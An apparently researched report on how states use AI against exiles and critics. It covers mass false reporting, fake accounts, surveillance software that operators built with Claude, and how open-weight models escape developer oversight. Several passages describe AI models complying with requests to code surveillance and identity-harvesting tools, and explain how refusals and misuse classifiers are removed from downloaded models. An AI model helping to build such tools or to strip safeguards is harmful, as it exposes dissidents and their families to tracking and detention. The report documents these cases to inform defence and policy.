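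A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to sound or pictures so that matching software can recognise them later. It can help a platform find fakes made with a cooperating company's tools, but compression, cropping or re-recording may damage it, and a person answering a phone call cannot read it. A provenance label is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited. An exile could use one to prove that their own video is authentic. A missing label proves nothing, because most genuine files have none and many platforms strip labels on upload. The letters to Lau's neighbours were on paper, where a file's label does not survive.

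Open-weight tools avoid most of these measures. Their users face no consent check, can usually turn off watermarking, and don't have to attach a label. CryptoSlate writes that open-source and black-market voice tools rarely have the watermarking and opt-in rules of commercial ones. It offers no test to support this, but nothing compels the developers of such tools to adopt those rules.

Labels also do little against sexual images, which can humiliate a woman even when every viewer knows they are fake. She needs the platform to take them down. When Ni went to the police, they told her she could only report the posts to X. X's automated system found that the posts broke no rule. X suspended the account after the Guardian asked about it, according to HRIC.

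## Smear campaigns, fake accounts and false complaints against critics

X's automated moderation rejected Apple Peiqing Ni's genuine complaint about faked images of her. People who want to silence critics target the same kind of system with mass reporting, which means filing many false complaints so that a platform restricts or removes a critic's account. They often combine this with smears and fake accounts. The fullest description of how a state might organise these tactics comes from someone who used ChatGPT to improve related paperwork.

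### The "cyber special operations" reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described one ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party and other adversaries, in China and abroad. The user had a motive to exaggerate, because people write status reports for others, usually superiors. Lyngaas's *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* instead compares this use of ChatGPT to keeping a diary.

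According to one draft report, 300 operators worked in the user's province, and other updates mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI could not verify these staff numbers. The user described thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms, with tens of thousands of posts there and millions more on Chinese networks. At various times they mentioned over 100 tactics, including stirring up quarrels among dissidents, hacking their livestreams, and targeting their families and mental health.

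OpenAI could check some of the user's other claims, and the best evidence came from a campaign against a politician rather than an exile. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to the report, the operators had launched several hashtags. OpenAI found one of them, an odd phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, often posted by newly created accounts.

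The user therefore knew about a real operation while it was under way. They also recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, a setback that someone inventing a success would probably have left out. Both facts make the user's claims about exiles more credible, but each claim still needs its own evidence.

### Claims that OpenAI could match

The user claimed that the teams had built a website publishing sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, to put psychological pressure on them. They called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". In May 2024, OpenAI had already publicly linked a site with exactly those words in its logo to Spamouflage, the pro-Beijing network behind the Canadian deepfakes. The match confirms that the site existed but not that the user's colleagues built it, since they could have been taking credit for another unit's work.

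Another report described how operators had made a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian and posted them in large numbers to spread the false claim that he was dead. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that such material had circulated that August. OpenAI also found an X account named the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", created in July 2023, which posted an obituary on 24 August. The rumour clearly spread as the user described, but OpenAI could not attribute the X account to a particular operation. OpenAI does not say that AI produced the obituary or the pictures.

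The user also described efforts to harass the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", and attacks on Safeguard Defenders, the group Laura Harth works for. OpenAI found one X account that had taken part in attacks on Li, Safeguard Defenders and Takaichi. In January 2025 it posted nine replies, with insults and accusations of spying, to a tweet in which Li quoted a Safeguard Defenders study. It then posted nothing until 19 November, when it published five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag. A single account is weak evidence of a link, but a private individual would be unlikely to have this posting history.

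Li has also faced pressure offline. He told ICIJ (2026) that strangers threatened him after the Chinese authorities found his address in Italy. Jiang Shengda, an artist and activist in France, said that officials in Beijing had interrogated his father and demanded that Jiang stop working with Li. In March 2026, according to Safeguard Defenders' *Italy expels 8 Chinese on national security grounds*, Italy issued expulsion orders against eight Chinese nationals after years of investigations into the surveillance and harassment of Li. Three were deported at once and four had already left. The eight may have had no connection to the ChatGPT user's unit, but the case shows that a Western government took the threat to Li seriously enough to act.

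OpenAI also found online posts that partly matched the user's description of a smear campaign. The user said operators had invented claims linking three dissidents, including Wang Dan, to a sex scandal. Posts naming the same three people together, often in homophobic and pornographic language, had appeared on blogs, Reddit, YouTube and other sites since about mid-2023.

### Claims without public evidence

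The user's most dramatic claims have the least support. The user wrote, for example, that Chinese operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. The user did not name the dissident, and OpenAI reports no independent evidence of the encounter.

In another report, the user quoted a Chinese security official as saying that operators had forged papers from a US county court and presented them to a social media platform to try to get content removed. The official said the operators had not finished the attempt but thought it had potential. OpenAI does not know which platform received the papers and could not confirm that any did. The official's account may be somewhat more credible because it describes an unfinished attempt rather than a success.

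These gaps exist partly because OpenAI had only the user's prompts and what anyone can find online. A platform would know whether it had received a forged court order, and a dissident would know whether a supposed official had visited or called.

### Turning moderation against a critic

Large platforms receive far more complaints than their staff can read, so software sorts them and sometimes acts on them. This gives attackers an advantage, because a false complaint takes almost no effort to send, while the critic may lose access to their audience until somebody corrects the mistake. The attacker only has to get the platform to enforce a rule, and does not need to convince the public that the critic did anything wrong.

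According to the ChatGPT user, operators used this method against Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X. They posted abuse under Hui's tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints that his replies broke X's rules. Provoking the target makes a false complaint harder to recognise, because a moderator who sees only the angry reply is judging real bad behaviour. The user claimed that X had restricted Hui's account as a result.

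They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts resembling Hui's, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. This tactic works if new readers cannot tell which account is his, even if his followers are not fooled.

On 29 November 2025 OpenAI found that X had indeed restricted the account, and that several copies with Hui's name and picture appeared in search results instead of the real account. Some of the copies showed an email address and phone number that were not on Hui's own profile, possibly as further harassment. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the complaints or that they caused the restriction, which only X could establish.

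The user said that teams had set up fake accounts on Bluesky, a rival to X, to get there before leading dissidents did. OpenAI found five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches imitating Li and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School.

Meta removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government, according to *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021). Its members submitted hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. They also copied a target's account and used the copy to report the original as the impostor, according to Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network*. Both profiles show the same name and photograph, so the complaint looks plausible to a moderator at first sight.

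Meta runs the complaint system and could see the complaints themselves, so the Vietnamese case is better evidence of mass reporting than the claims about Hui. It is weaker evidence of transnational repression, because Gleicher does not say that the targets lived abroad or that the government ran the network. Hanoi claimed that the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. The network dates from 2021, and its members mostly used authentic and duplicate accounts, so mass reporting on this scale did not depend on language models.

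AI can make false complaints more convincing. The ChatGPT user described a campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X in which operators used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments, sent terrorist images by direct message and filed false reports. The user once suggested that some of these reports included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. If platforms demanded proof with each complaint, fake screenshots would get around the requirement, and genuine victims would have more work.

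### What AI did and what people did

ChatGPT's confirmed role in the operations was mainly clerical. The user gave it drafts of internal reports to edit, and the posts that OpenAI traced online did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user's reports also mentioned using AI for monitoring, profiling targets, translation, writing content and internal documentation. Teams supposedly did this work mostly with locally run open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, whose use OpenAI could not observe. Limited outside evidence suggests that operators used AI for content. The creator of an anti-Takaichi account on Pixiv had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

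People did much of the remaining work. According to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures online as if somebody else had made them. Officers might also make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In these examples the critics were in China or had family there. Somebody also had to pose as the immigration official and, in the Takaichi campaign, ask Japanese influencers for support. A model could write the script for either conversation, but it could not put up a poster or question a father in Beijing.

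Chinese police had allegedly built a similar organisation before language models were widely available. In April 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* announced a criminal complaint against members of the "912 Special Project Working Group", a Ministry of Public Security task force in Beijing. Prosecutors allege that its members created thousands of fake personas to harass Chinese democracy activists and spread official propaganda. New members allegedly received a guide to creating and maintaining fake accounts, including how to avoid appearing to flood a platform. The ministry allegedly tracked officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without being caught.

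Following a standing order from headquarters, the group allegedly used its accounts to send death threats to one well-known critic and to demand that the American authorities arrest the critic. Its members also allegedly disrupted online meetings, posting threats in the chat during a commemoration of the Tiananmen massacre and drowning out another meeting with loud music and screams. The 34 officers are believed to live in China and were still at large when the charges were announced, so no court has tested the allegations.

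If the allegations are true, the ministry already had the staff, the fake accounts and a bureaucracy to manage them. Language models could take over some of the staff's writing and translation and give each persona a more distinctive voice. The "cyber special operations" reports suggest that human staff remained important, since one province supposedly still employed 300 operators although the organisation was also using AI.

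Some harassers may not be paid by any government. Human Rights Watch cautions that not all online abuse of China's critics can be traced to Beijing, but argues that the government's arrest warrants and bounties mark exiles as targets for others. Outsiders may be unable to tell people who join in voluntarily from paid operators.

### Later campaigns in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two more groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Both focused mainly on American politics but also targeted dissidents.

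The operators of the first were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short comments insulting him, to direct at his team's X account. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The operators also tried to harass other Chinese commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi. They used ChatGPT for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several platforms, which contributes more directly to running fake accounts than editing a report does.

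The operators also tried to redirect a critic instead of silencing them. They posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States, and had ChatGPT write messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer there to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI considered the use of invented immigrants to steer an influencer a new tactic.

A user in the second group called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The group asked for batches of short, colloquial comments, some of which were meant to harass Chinese dissidents. Its users wrote like people associated with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution employed them.

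Before the Tibetan Parliament-in-Exile elections on 26 April, Spamouflage used 90 Facebook profiles and 13 Instagram profiles to attack exile leaders and question the vote, according to DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026). Many posts portrayed Penpa Tsering, the re-elected political leader, as corrupt and power-hungry. Others took up real disputes among Tibetans. In one case, the profiles shared a genuine user's post about a parliamentarian's allegedly falsified biography and added unrelated complaints about sectarian infighting and spending.

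Some of the Facebook profiles in this campaign had attacked Penpa Tsering in July 2022. DFRLab found that the pictures from 2022 were of lower quality than those from 2026, probably because the operators had no AI image generator then. Even so, almost nobody outside the network responded to the 2026 posts, though one in a Tibet-related group started an active discussion.

In June and July, the Spamouflage network began altering flyers for events critical of the Communist Party. Fulde-Hardy (2026) reports in *Save the Date for Spamouflage* that fake accounts on Facebook and X spread the altered flyers, along with false information about a Safeguard Defenders event and protests by Tibetan and Uyghur groups in Europe and the United States. Graphika, which tracks the network, had not seen it do this before. Even a false flyer that few people see could spoil a small protest by sending a few dozen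 supporters to the wrong place. Graphika's public summary does not state whether the operators used AI to alter the flyers or whether anyone missed an event.

The best-known disruption of an event that year involved none of these methods. RightsCon, a large annual conference on human rights and technology, was due to open in Lusaka, Zambia, on 5 May, with more than 2,600 people expected, but it did not go ahead. Its organiser, Access Now, said Zambian officials had told it of pressure from Chinese diplomats over issues including the participation of Taiwanese activists. Amnesty International criticised the decision in *Last-minute postponement of RightsCon appears a brazen act of Chinese transnational repression* (2026).

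Freedom House's *Canceling RightsCon is not Transnational Repression* (2026) disagrees that the cancellation was transnational repression, because Chinese authorities did not threaten, harm or block the travel of mainland dissidents or members of targeted diasporas. It classes the cancellation as malign foreign influence that served some of the same aims. The disagreement is about definitions, since both organisations describe diplomatic pressure on a host government. That pressure is not evidence of an online harassment campaign, let alone one that used AI.

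### Few readers, but some silenced critics

The "cyber special operations" did badly by the usual measures of online influence. In one update, the user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3 percent, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The figure is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the user's own unit.

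Even those 150 posts may not have reached many real people. In the Tibetan campaign, fake profiles shared one post more than 300 times without any response from genuine users. Fake shares could also have lifted some of the unit's posts over the threshold. Most of the anti-Takaichi posts that OpenAI found had no engagement, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, though platforms may have removed other posts before OpenAI looked.

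The user's reports, however, referred to dissidents who had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely because of the harassment, and to accounts that platforms had taken down. OpenAI could not confirm that the operations caused any of this, but says the claims "should not be taken lightly". The accounts of Li, Hui and the pro-Taiwan user were still active at the end of November 2025, but these three people are a poor sample because OpenAI does not identify the dissidents who supposedly gave up.

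Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argues in the company's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that likes and retweets are the wrong measure and that the operation's "institutional capacity" matters more. Capacity shows how much a state is prepared to spend on silencing people, but not whether the spending works. A better measure would be how many targets stopped speaking, lost their accounts or lost contact with their readers, compared with similar critics who were not attacked. Platforms have some of the data needed, including who complained about whom and which complaints led to a restriction.

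Until someone makes that comparison, the best evidence that harassment silences people is still what exiles told the Citizen Lab.

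## Building surveillance software with AI, and running it without the developer

An officer who asks a language model to analyse exiles' posts has to ask again for each exile, and the AI company can stop the analysis at once by banning the officer's account. If the officer instead asks the model to write a program that collects and sorts posts, the program keeps working after the conversation ends, and colleagues who have never used the model can run it. The company cannot remove the program from the officer's computer.

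Some surveillance programs built with AI also call a language model while they run, for instance to summarise what they have collected. A ban by the AI company disables that part of the program if the model runs on the company's servers, but not if it runs on the operator's own machines.

In most of the monitoring cases, Claude itself read the material. Anthropic also found operators using AI "in place of an engineering workforce", most clearly in Iran and Mali.

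### Two Iranian units and a shared case system

Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two surveillance units in GTG-34007, the Iranian case in which a separate actor cloned three writers' voices. Both units were linked to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Anthropic found evidence that the users responded to tasks set by senior government officials and vetted candidates for official posts.

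Both units entered what they collected into "Arman", a case-management system in which provincial units feed a central database. A person's file contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab for "action". Anthropic does not explain what officials recorded there.

One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. The organisation claimed to keep a database of Iranians' identity records and to have monitored and profiled 6,388 people in one year. That is about 18 people a day, which is plausible for an organisation of this size, but the figure is self-reported and could include profiles with very little information.

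This unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman from the system's own source code, and to run the network analysis of 155,216 tweets that named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Network analysis typically treats accounts as points and their replies, mentions or reposts as lines between them, then looks for the points that connect many others. It can find an organiser with few followers, but it can also pick out a journalist whom all sides quote.

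The 39 accounts are the clearest link between this mostly domestic operation and exiles. A database that connects social media accounts to national IDs could help officials use an exile's account to identify relatives in Iran, though Anthropic does not report that anyone used it this way. Iranians abroad also face physical danger. Filterwatch lists a plot to lure a London-based journalist to Iraq and kidnap them, but nothing published connects that plot to Arman.

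The other unit, in Qom, used Claude for its software engineering. The unit's main product was a Firefox extension called "al-Najm al-thāqib", Arabic for "the piercing star". The extension looked like a tool for checking prayer times, but a member of the unit used it to harvest identities in bulk from major social networks. Anthropic says the extension was put into real use but doesn't say how many identities it collected.

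The Qom unit also had Claude help build:

- a tool for unmasking users of a messaging service;
- a tool for matching phone numbers to identities;
- a phishing page for national ID details;
- a bot for mass reporting on Telegram.

Other operators then used the unit's tools to monitor and profile Iranians. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many requests for software.

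According to Anthropic, the two units shared no code or staff, but each used Claude to solve the same technical problems with Arman. This suggests that local officials no longer had to wait for a central engineering team to fix a system they found hard to use.

Two other Iranian actors built tools mainly for use inside the country. One, GTG-30005, had Claude design parts of a surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers. The same account built software to analyse the 244 members of a private Telegram group, using data exported from the group that day. Someone with access to the group presumably exported the data, so a single informer in a diaspora group could expose all its members in the same way.

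The other actor, GTG-30006, used Claude to develop spyware and download pages that posed as censorship-circumvention tools or a Farsi news brand. The pages were meant to deliver the malicious files only to visitors in Iran, not to exiles abroad. But the spyware recorded what a person typed in Telegram and took screenshots, which could show both sides of a chat with a relative abroad. Anthropic saw the actor use Claude to build and test these tools, but not to run live operations.

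### One consultant's platform in Mali

The largest system in Anthropic's report, Lakana 360, was built for domestic surveillance in Mali. In GTG-50027, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build it for the state intelligence service. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) notes that the service answers to a military junta. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security forces detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

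Lakana 360 covers all three of Mali's national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Anthropic lists features that recognise a person's voice when they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, infer secret meetings, and alert officials when someone on a watch list enters or leaves an area. The platform can also match people against the national biometric registry.

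One component uses a language model to write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of the records involved. At the operator's request, the software no longer prompts users for one before producing a dossier, and it keeps the data indefinitely.

The consultant needed access to the phone networks and the civil registry, which only the state could provide, and used Claude in place of the team of engineers who would otherwise have turned that access into a working product. Anthropic could see the design and the code, but it does not report how accurate the voice matching is or how many people the service has investigated with the platform.

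Anthropic banned the account, which interrupted the consultant's design work but not the platform. Lakana 360 runs entirely on the customer's premises and uses local language models. Anthropic does not name these models, but they are probably open-weight, because developers of closed models do not normally let customers download them.

Anthropic does not connect Lakana 360 to any operation against Malians abroad. The software could still affect them, because call records show which numbers in Mali an exile in Paris phones, and the police could use those records to find relatives or friends to question. An encrypted app would protect the content of the calls, but using one could get the person in Mali flagged.

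### What a downloadable model changes

People who use a closed model send each request to its developer's servers, where the developer can store and check the request and close the user's account. A security service that downloads an open-weight model can run it on machines without an internet connection. The developer then has no record of the service's requests and no account to close, and cannot recall the downloaded copy.

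The operator also controls the safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone who has the parameters can train the model further to weaken those refusals. Misuse classifiers, which are separate systems that flag or block harmful requests, usually run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the model can leave them out.

These advantages depend on where the model runs. Many people use open-weight models through a company's website or programming interface, and that company can see their requests just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot went further, secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days,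 including one customer's requests that exposed working credentials tied to a Russian defence agency. The accusation comes from a competitor, but if it is true, some users who chose a Chinese service were unknowingly sending their data to an American company.

The best open-weight models are very large, so running them locally takes a lot of hardware. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days, according to *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). A national intelligence service can probably afford the machines for a model of this size, while a county police office may have to use a smaller one.

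### Evidence that security bodies use open-weight models

Because local use leaves no record with an AI company, most of the evidence comes from what users happened to reveal elsewhere. For example, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit a monthly report on "cyber special operations", which claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with two open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm the trials. The claim is believable, since the models are free and OpenAI had already seen users in China planning to use open-weight models for monitoring and phishing. But it does not show that the models worked well or that the teams used them against exiles.

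*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, draws on procurement notices and Chinese police journals from 2025. It found dozens of military procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek. Police forces were trying out DeepSeek for combining case data, writing incident reports and advising officers on the spot, but most of these uses were still pilots. According to the study, the police mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and local forces still depended heavily on manpower.

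The study's source for that last assessment is a 2024 book published before DeepSeek-R1 was released, so it can support the point about manpower but hardly the one about DeepSeek. The police journals are also an uncertain guide to practice, because articles about what a new technology could do for policing tend to describe hopes as well.

Some Chinese security bodies still preferred a closed American model in 2026. The municipal cyber police unit in GTG-14021 used Claude Code even though Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and could see the unit's work. The unit may have found Claude better or more convenient than free Chinese models, which were evidently not a complete substitute. This preference may be weakening as bans make closed models less attractive. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that the company had seen actors move to open-source models after its safeguards or bans caused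 them too much trouble.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He finds the first publicly available closed model to have reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

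The lag changes as new models come out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. On its own index, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a less favorable estimate. It puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are kept secret. The private benchmarks may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally train it on them.

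By Raschka's measure, no publicly available closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before September, after Anthropic had shut down the surveillance operations in its report. A state could therefore now download a model with more general ability than any those operators used. If open-weight models instead lag closed ones by eight to ten months, the longer estimate, the best of them would roughly equal closed models from February to April, when Anthropic was still finding such operations.

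A model's general ability is only a rough guide to how well it does a particular task, since a model that codes well may write poor Syrian Arabic. But Kimi K3 already did about as well as the closed models at working out where people live from their posts. A lag of a few months behind the closed models gives exiles little protection when older models were already good enough.

### The argument over releasing weights

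Dissidents also have reasons to want models that no company can monitor. The Human Rights Foundation, an American non-profit that supports dissidents, recommends TranslateGemma in *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (2026). TranslateGemma is a set of open translation models from Google that cover 55 languages. An exile can use them to translate a witness's letter on a laptop without sending it to anyone. Models that run locally also keep working when a government shuts down the internet. The foundation also made a video in which an exiled Burmese activist learns to run a language model on his own computer.

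The foundation does not reject closed models. At an event it held in January 2026, eight dissidents worked with software developers, and most teams used Claude Code to build their tools within 28 hours. However, the foundation warned that the provider of a closed model may be able to see users' queries and files. Someone preparing testimony from a prison camp may reasonably decide that this risk is too high, even if they trust the company, because a hacker or a court could obtain its records.

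In a later newsletter, the Human Rights Foundation praised new open-weight models as ones that individuals can run "in any country, under any government". People who work for those governments can run them too. Not all objections to open weights are about repression. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape" of "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in whether open-weight models dominate.

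A practical objection to restricting releases is that no Western government controls the main supply of open-weight models. Stanford HAI calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global market. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights but evidently considers the risk acceptable, partly because open release has spread Chinese technology around the world. If only American companies stopped publishing weights, exiles would have fewer models to choose from, and security services could still download Chinese models such as Kimi.

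Open weights probably matter less to China's police than to the police of a country without AI companies. Chinese agencies could get models from domestic firms even if those firms didn't release the weights. Mali has no comparable industry, so without open weights its intelligence service would have found it harder to run the dossier writer on its own premises. But ending open releases would not have prevented Lakana 360, because the interception needs no language model and the consultant built the platform with a closed one.

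Exiles may not need the strongest open-weight models. A small translation model meets one of their most common needs and would be little help in building an interception platform, although a security service could use it to read exiles' posts. Larger models are harder to judge, because the same coding ability helps a dissident build a secure messaging tool and a police unit build a data-harvesting tool.

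Exiles could also use encrypted services to keep their requests private. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, has released Confer, which is designed to process encrypted prompts so that neither he nor the server can read them. A dissident could then use a large model without owning the hardware or trusting the provider. But the provider would also be unable to read a security service's prompts, so it would lose the kind of evidence on which Anthropic and OpenAI based their reports.

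## How far AI has changed the scale and effect of these campaigns

AI could lower the cost of transnational repression, let states pursue more people, or silence more of them, but one of these effects does not guarantee the next. A security service that can compile dossiers more cheaply might cut staff instead of pursuing more people, and an exile who never notices the extra attention may keep speaking out. The published evidence is strongest on cost and weakest on silencing.

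### Cheaper work

The boldest claim about cost comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The Chinese religious affairs unit supposedly replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic does not give the size of the unit before or after, so outsiders cannot calculate the saving. But if, for example, five people produced 3,000 investigations in a month of 22 working days, each would finish about 27 a day, or one every 18 minutes. At that pace they could do little more than skim what the model had written.

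Anthropic's account-linking test provides firmer numbers. A person would need about 2.5 hours to read its median file of 37,000 words, and Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess it. At those rates, ten analysts could read 32 such files in an eight-hour day, and one model running for 24 hours could assess about 131.

This comparison understates the model's advantage in two ways. The 2.5 hours cover only reading, while the 11 minutes include the analysis, and a state can run many copies of a model at once. But the comparison also leaves out checking, which can use up much of the time saved:

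| Arrangement | Files finished per day |
|---|---|
| Ten analysts read every file | 32 |
| One model assesses the files and nobody checks | about 131 |
| Two copies of the model assess the files and ten analysts check each for 30 minutes | 160 |
| Two copies of the model assess the files and ten analysts reread each in full | 32 |

An office that tolerates mistakes can skip the checks. If one assessment in ten were wrong, a single unchecked model would produce about 13 faulty files a day, and each could send the police to the wrong family.

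Acting on the files takes labour too. Suppose the ten analysts also had ten police officers to visit the relatives of people in the files, and each visit took one officer half a day. The officers could make 20 visits a day, whether the analysts gave them 32 files or 1,000. More files would help them choose whom to visit.

In some of the documented cases, AI mattered more for supplying skills the operator lacked, such as Arabic in the Syrian case, than for reading quickly. Without a model, the operator would have had to hire people or give up part of the project. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) draw a similar conclusion from Anthropic's cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of their article, the three Citizen Lab researchers think AI can replace some of the linguists, intelligence analysts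 and software engineers that digital repression used to depend on. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) makes the same point about state surveillance in general, arguing that AI did not originate authoritarian practices but greatly reduces the labour needed to maintain them.

### Reaching more people

In March 2026, Ron Deibert of the Citizen Lab told Canadian parliamentarians that a "tsunami" of new incidents of repression was coming to Canada, partly because AI makes repression cheaper. He gave two other reasons. One is the authoritarian turn he sees in the United States, where heavy government spending on surveillance technology enriches companies that also sell to autocrats. The other is Canada's new foreign policy, under which the prime minister has sought partnerships with China and India.

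If transnational repression surges, it will be hard to say how much of the increase AI caused, partly because the American government has dismantled some of its own defences. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points to the closure in August 2025 of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an intelligence office that had worked against transnational repression inside the United States. Weaker protection could lead to more attacks there even if no government used AI.

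The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) states that AI has "dramatically escalated the sophistication, scale and severity" of transnational repression in *How AI is powering transnational repression* (2026), its introduction to a study by Harrison and Wisniak. The study supports this claim less well than the wording suggests. Its main example of mass monitoring is an Egyptian system that scanned six platforms for 26 topics, including defamation of religion and calls for illegal demonstrations, and the study says only that such monitoring "may" extend to Egyptians abroad. Harrison and Wisniak's later article, also titled *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (2026), more cautiously states that AI did not create the practice but makes it faster, farther-reaching and more scalable, and acknowledges that much of what is known remains incomplete.

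Jacob Klein of Anthropic thinks AI makes surveillance cheaper but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. He told Axios that governments are "effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus". His company's cases fit this view, since in nearly all of the surveillance operations Anthropic found state-aligned organisations pursuing communities that the same governments had pursued before.

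Klein and Deibert could both be right, because Klein is talking about which groups a state targets and Deibert about how many people it can reach. A ministry that has always pursued Uyghurs could open files on 10,000 of them instead of 500 and still be targeting the same group. The dossiers Anthropic found did include obscure people, such as an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. But security services kept files on obscure people long before language models, and Anthropic had no earlier target list to compare them with. Its investigators may also recognise abuse against well-known targets more quickly, which would make the choice of targets look more stable than it is.

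In its tests of intelligence work, Anthropic identifies two ways in which easier analysis could expose more people. Small groups could do work that was previously beyond them, and well-resourced agencies could examine data they already hold but have never had the staff to go through. The second matters more for exiles from China or Iran, whose governments already hold records on almost everyone who left. This is a forecast based on what models can do in tests, not a count of people already affected.

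American intelligence agencies once made a similar forecast. Their assessment, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy*, was that governments "are likely to exploit" generative AI for transnational repression. According to the same assessment, at least 74 countries contracted with private companies for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, so many states had cross-border surveillance tools before they had good language models. The agencies' annual threat assessments for 2025 and 2026 do not discuss transnational repression, which leaves the public without an official update.

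The physical cases show little sign of AI's influence. Of the 126 incidents that Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recorded for 2025, 97 were detentions or unlawful deportations, and 69 of the 126 took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where governments helped one another. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026) counts 30 governments behind that year's incidents. These governments most needed a willing host state. The 40 Uyghur men whom Thailand sent to China had already spent more than ten years in Thai immigration detention, so China needed Thailand to hand them over and did not need AI to find them.

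AI could matter more when an exile is in hiding, because someone must find them before they can be detained. But according to the digest of Pundyk and colleagues' article, Anthropic's cases do not prove that any online reconnaissance led to a physical attack. The physical cases are therefore evidence against the idea that AI now drives abductions and deportations, but they provide little evidence about threats and monitoring, which the database leaves out.

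### Silencing people without an audience

Fake posts seldom find many readers. According to the Chinese operator's own figures, fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts were widely shared. This is good evidence that cheap AI propaganda is not turning the public against exiles, but much weaker evidence that exiles are safe, because a threat only has to reach the person it targets, and surveillance doesn't require an audience.

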